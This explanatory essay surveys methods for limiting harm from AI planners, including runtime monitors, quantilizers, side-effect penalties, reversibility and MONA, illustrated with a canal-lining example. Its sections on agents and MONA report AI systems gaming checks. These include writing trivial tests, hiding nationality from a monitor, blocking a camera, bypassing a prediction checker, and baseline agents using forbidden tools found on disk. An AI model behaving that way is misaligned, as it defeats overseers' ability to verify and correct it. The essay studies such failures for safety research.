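Suppose the contractors line two kilometres of canal at a time. Before each stage, the planner predicts the leakage, the flow at the far end and the water level in the nearest well three months later. The engineer measures all three. If any of them falls outside the predicted range, work stops and the planner makes a new plan from the measurements. The board can start without predicting how all 40 kilometres will turn out, and errors have less time to build up because each forecast starts from fresh data. But this works only if a mistake shows up in something the engineer measures, and soon enough for stopping to help.

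Developers of AI agents use the same method, partly to save money. A language model that chooses one action at a time can respond to each result, but it is expensive because it rereads the task before every action. A model that writes several actions at once is cheaper, but it may carry on after the first one fails. In *As Expected?* (2026), Zhu, Che and colleagues had models write down the result they expected from each action. If the actual result didn't match, the agent discarded the remaining actions and planned again. In one example, an agent without this check tried to put a glass cup into a closed oven, failed, and then switched on the empty oven.

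| | Household tasks in text | Science tasks in text | Household tasks from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 |
| Up to five actions, no check | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 |
| Up to five actions, with the check | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 |

These are average scores out of 100. With the check, agents did about as well as agents that chose one action at a time, and cost 29–35% less to run. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have exactly the expected results and still be part of a bad strategy, and that the check comes after the action, so it cannot prevent an irreversible one.

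Other developers have tried the method on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out without instructions. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, tests it against everything seen so far, and plans inside it. A separate program then carries out the plan and halts as soon as the screen differs from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on a measure that compares its efficiency with people's. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it instead of considering others. The agent could also bypass the program that checks its predictions. Nobody has yet cleanly tested which parts of the system matter.

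Wu (2026) reports in *Kepler* that a similar system using Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on all 25 games. That score is for final runs, after the agent had learned each game, so it isn't comparable with Rodionov's. Wu also reports that if the agent's model crashes or predicts nothing, the action goes ahead anyway, which can let a mistaken plan continue. We don't know how much the checking helped, because the six agents meant to work without the system's tools, as a comparison, all found the tools on the disk and used them. Another developer's agent, with an 11-line prompt and the ordinary Claude Code software, scored 96.2 on its first attempt, so the language model may account for most of the performance.

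A model can pass nearly every check and still lack a rule the agent needs, as happened in one of Wu's games. According to the agent's notes, its model reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded screen changes, or 99.7%. Yet the agent searched about 410 million possibilities without finding a way to finish the last level. The model lacked a rule about how things deflect, which was visible in the game's animations but not in the still frames the agent had been using.

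### Checking that the world still fits a proof

These agents check their observations against a model that nobody has proved safe. A method called ModelPlex starts from a proof and checks, while the machine is running, that the world still behaves as the proof assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* applies it to self-driving cars, but a canal gate is simpler. Suppose the canal overflows at 200 centimetres, a program reads the level every minute, and the first reading is below 150. The verified model has four rules:

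1. The program orders the gate to shut whenever it reads 150 centimetres or more.
2. The gate is fully shut within 10 minutes of the order.
3. Until the gate is shut, the level rises by at most 4 centimetres a minute.
4. Once the gate is shut, the level does not rise.

The reading before the order must have been below 150, so the level at the time of the order is below 154. It can rise by at most another 40 centimetres before the gate shuts, so it stays below 194 and the canal doesn't overflow.

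ModelPlex turns the rules into a test of whether the model could have moved from each measured state to the next. If it could, the safety proof also applies to the second state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. If the level jumps by 7 centimetres in a minute, or the gate is still open after 10 minutes, the test fails and the system switches to a fallback such as a spillway. With driftwood in the gate, the test would fail while the level was still below 194. A spillway that stopped the rise within a minute would keep the level below 198.

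The test can also cover the program's decisions. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this makes it possible to use an unverified controller. For example, an AI system could run the gate, and the monitor would overrule any decision to leave the gate open at 150 centimetres.

With such a monitor, the board doesn't have to predict whether driftwood will come down the river, but it does need accurate measurements of every quantity in the test and a fallback that works when the model has failed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states that the system is safe as long as the test passes, and that the test detects a departure from the model at the earliest possible moment, when recovery is still possible *in the model*. In the real canal, the driftwood could prevent recovery by blocking the spillway too. And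 since the four rules don't mention the wells, the wells could run dry without the test failing.

### Choosing at random among the better ordinary plans

Monitors and staged construction help after work has started. A *quantilizer*, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, changes how the planner chooses a plan. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one its model overrates, which is called the optimizer's curse. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer instead ranks ordinary plans by estimated value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. A probability distribution defines which plans are ordinary, for example by how likely human engineers are to propose each one.

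This puts a limit on expected harm, even if the ranking is badly wrong:

1. Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary engineer proposes plan a, and let h(a) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. The expected harm from ordinary engineers is H = Σ D(a)h(a).
2. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q. Dividing their probabilities by q makes them add up to 1, and every other plan gets a probability of zero. So the quantilizer's probability of choosing any plan, Q(a), is at most D(a)/q.
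3. Its expected harm is therefore Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q = H/q.

Suppose engineers are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 schemes. One would ruin the groundwater and cost the valley 200 million, and the rest are harmless. The expected harm from an ordinary engineer's proposal is 0.2 million. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 schemes that look best. In the worst case, the ruinous scheme is one of them, so its probability rises from 0.1% to 1% and the expected harm is 2 million, ten times the engineer's. If the model mistakenly ranked that scheme first, a planner that always took the top scheme would cost the valley the full 200 million.

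The board therefore needs to know how harmful ordinary schemes are on average, but it doesn't have to predict what any particular scheme will do. If one ordinary scheme in 50 ruins the wells, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could ruin them up to 20% of the time. If one in ten does, the bound is 100%, which gives no protection. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit of planning. With q = 0.5, the risk in the first case is at most 4%, but the quantilizer only picks at random from the better half of ordinary schemes.

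The bound also holds only if the board counts harms without subtracting unforeseen benefits. Suppose half of ordinary schemes bring an unforeseen gain of 10 million and half an unforeseen loss of 10 million. These average to zero, but the tenth of schemes that the planner ranks highest could all come from the losing half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if there is no limit on unforeseen gains or losses, quantilizers have no guarantee, and only copying the ordinary distribution has one.

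Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than an agent that imitated all the human demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, though it did not strictly cover the trained quantilizers because they only approximated the ideal one.

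The bound weakens when a planner quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose a harm requires six unusual steps in a row, and an ordinary engineer takes each with a probability of one in ten, so the whole sequence has a chance of one in a million. A planner that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can make each step ten times as likely, which could make the harm certain. If it draws the whole plan at once, the chance is at most ten in a million, but then somebody has to know how likely engineers are to propose each complete plan. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a trusted distribution would come from. They also point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilize. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a maximiser if that counted as bizarre behaviour, but this would not help if ordinary engineers often let optimising software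 finish their designs.

### Limiting side effects

An overseer can also penalise an agent for changing the world too much. *Attainable utility preservation* measures change by its effect on what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has managed to state it.

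Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the definition. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, numbered from 1 to N. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for goal i. Let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

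scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is its main reward and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose the auxiliary goals are full wells and a healthy river, and λ is 20:

| Action | Main reward | Attainable for wells | Attainable for river | Penalty / scale | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
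| Patch the worst leaks | 4 | 49 | 49 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| Line the canals | 10 | 20 | 45 | 0.35 | 3.0 |

The agent patches the leaks. The board didn't have to list every way of harming the wells, because the penalty covers any action that makes them harder to keep full. But the agent uses its own model to calculate the attainable values. If that model has no link between canals and wells, the agent calculates that lining the canals leaves the value for wells at 50. The final score for lining then rises to 9, and the agent lines the canals.

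The measure can fail even if the model is perfect. Suppose the agent can open a drain that dries out waterlogged fields but lowers the water in the wells by 10 centimetres a month. The wells now hold ten metres of water. The only auxiliary goal earns 1 for each month in which they hold more than five metres, and the monthly discount factor is 0.99. The attainable discounted total is 100 if the agent does nothing, and it is still 100 if the agent opens the drain, because an agent pursuing only the auxiliary goal could close the drain next month with 9.9 metres left. The penalty is therefore zero, and the agent opens the drain. It then leaves the drain open, which counts as doing nothing and so never has a penalty, and after fifty months the wells are down to five metres.

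The measure fails because it counts what the agent *could* do for the wells, not what it will do. A designer could instead compare the wells several years later with and without the open drain, but that would require the kind of long-range forecast the board was trying to avoid.

The choice of λ also matters. With λ at 10 in the table, lining scores 6.5 and patching 3.8. Overman and Bayati propose learning λ from experience. They replace the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers, then raise λ after a bad outcome and lower it slightly after a good one. They prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed a chosen target, provided that enough caution makes the agent safe. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent, and its violation rate stayed close to the target. This method could suit a gate program that makes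 thousands of small decisions and soon gets feedback on each, but not a single decision to line the canals, because the guarantee applies only to the average over many decisions.

### Preferring actions that can be undone

A simpler rule is to favour actions the board can reverse, such as changes to gate timings, so that it doesn't have to foresee every effect.

For AI agents that use software tools, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A change to the gate timings can meet all three if the board reverses it before farmers respond. Lining the canals fails the third even if the contractors could remove the concrete, because by then some farmers may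 have planted orchards that depend on the extra water.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show how undoing an action can go wrong. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its old contents but erased what a colleague had written since. In Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the documented way to undo a change lost the record of an unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools and put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending information to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with AI help, he agreed with the original in 75 cases and judged the action harder to undo in 67, so a label of "reversible" needs checking as well.

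Few current systems can undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reports that undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise notes that developers can always roll back an agent's context, but only some of its effects on the world.

Whether damage counts as reversible also depends on how much time is allowed for recovery. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores how easily an agent can return to a state by the highest expected value of γ^N it can achieve, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps needed. If drained wells take 30 years to refill, a monthly γ of 0.99 gives a score of 0.99^360, or about 0.03, so the damage counts as nearly permanent. Without discounting, the score depends only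 on the chance of ever getting back, so the same damage scores 1, or fully reversible, even if villagers need the water next year.

### Rewarding steps that people approve in advance

The methods so far restrict a planner after its training. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what the planner learns.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's reward for a step includes everything good that follows from it. A planner rewarded for moisture readings might learn to put the sensors next to the canals and later water only those spots. An engineer who looked at either step alone might see nothing wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*. They propose replacing later rewards with an overseer's judgement. At step i, the two kinds of agent learn to maximise

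- ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

where r is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the step will help later. Putting the sensors by the canals earns approval only if the engineer sees a good reason for it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive at step i to control later states or rewards. The board can therefore wait for the results of one step before it approves the next, without giving the planner a reason to rig those results. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

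They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned rewards for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests that it never saw.
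- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each one from its rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.
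- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected rewards for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model decided on each rewritten application, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The agent again encoded nationality, this time in the tone of the text. So if the engineer approved steps because the planner's simulator predicted good harvests, she would lose much of MONA's protection.

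MONA also lowers performance. In the loan task, the MONA model scored about as well as possible without information about nationality, but lower than the model that cheated. MONA can also keep a model from learning legitimate strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since nobody would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but propose it for cases where people can't trust either their measures of success or their ability to detect cheating.

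With MONA, the board doesn't have to work out what tricks a planner might spread over many steps. But each step has to be small enough for people to judge, because MONA doesn't prevent a single harmful step that looks good. The overseer's own model also has to be right. If the engineer believes that lining canals can't affect wells, she will approve the lining, and the planner will learn to propose it.

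### A late, permanent harm from a new kind of plan

Suppose the planner proposes an alternative to concrete: injecting a gel into the gravel under the canals. Nobody has ever done this. The leaks stop at once, and the wells stay full because water also reaches them from elsewhere. But the gel creeps slowly through the ground. After nine years it blocks the gravel that feeds the wells, and nobody can get it out. (The gel is invented.)

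Working in stages would not prevent this if the engineer measured only leakage, flow and well levels. At two kilometres every three months, the contractors would finish all 40 kilometres in five years, with every forecast correct, and the first well would fail four years later. A runtime monitor using the same measurements would also miss the problem. Either method could give a warning years earlier if the model predicted that the gel would stay in place and somebody measured whether it had moved.

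A side-effect penalty would work better here than it did with the drain, provided the model predicted that the gel would spread. Even an agent devoted to the wells could not remove the gel, so injecting it would reduce what that agent could achieve. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, losing the wells permanently after nine years removes about a third of their value. With a factor of 0.9, it removes about a thousandth of one per cent, so the penalty is close to zero. If the model predicts that the gel will stay in place, there is no penalty for the wells at any discount factor.

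Under MONA, the planner would have no incentive to choose the gel to get five years of excellent readings. But the engineer would still approve the gel if she also expected it to stay in place. She could reject every step she didn't fully understand, but then she would reject some good inventions too.

A quantilizer would never choose the gel if no ordinary engineer would propose it, even if nobody knew that the gel spreads. It would also exclude a harmless gel that no ordinary engineer would propose. This protection depends on having the true distribution of ordinary plans, but in practice developers would probably train an AI system to imitate engineers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that must stay close to such an imitator, as measured by KL divergence. It finds that any simple unprecedented event can allow the agent to maximise its reward, because the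 imitator is uncertain about what people would do next. Quantilizers have a different constraint but also rely on the imitator. If a new kind of drought led the imitator to give untested injections a probability of 2%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose one 20% of the time.

Preferring reversible actions requires the least foresight. The board only has to know that nobody can remove the gel, which it can find out without knowing anything about the wells. It can't simply ban irreversible actions, since the weir and the concrete are also hard to undo. But it can ask for stronger evidence before approving one, such as a trial in an isolated bed of gravel with no wells nearby. If the gel crept a metre a month, measurements after one year would show it 12 metres from where the contractors had put it, eight years before it could have reached a well.
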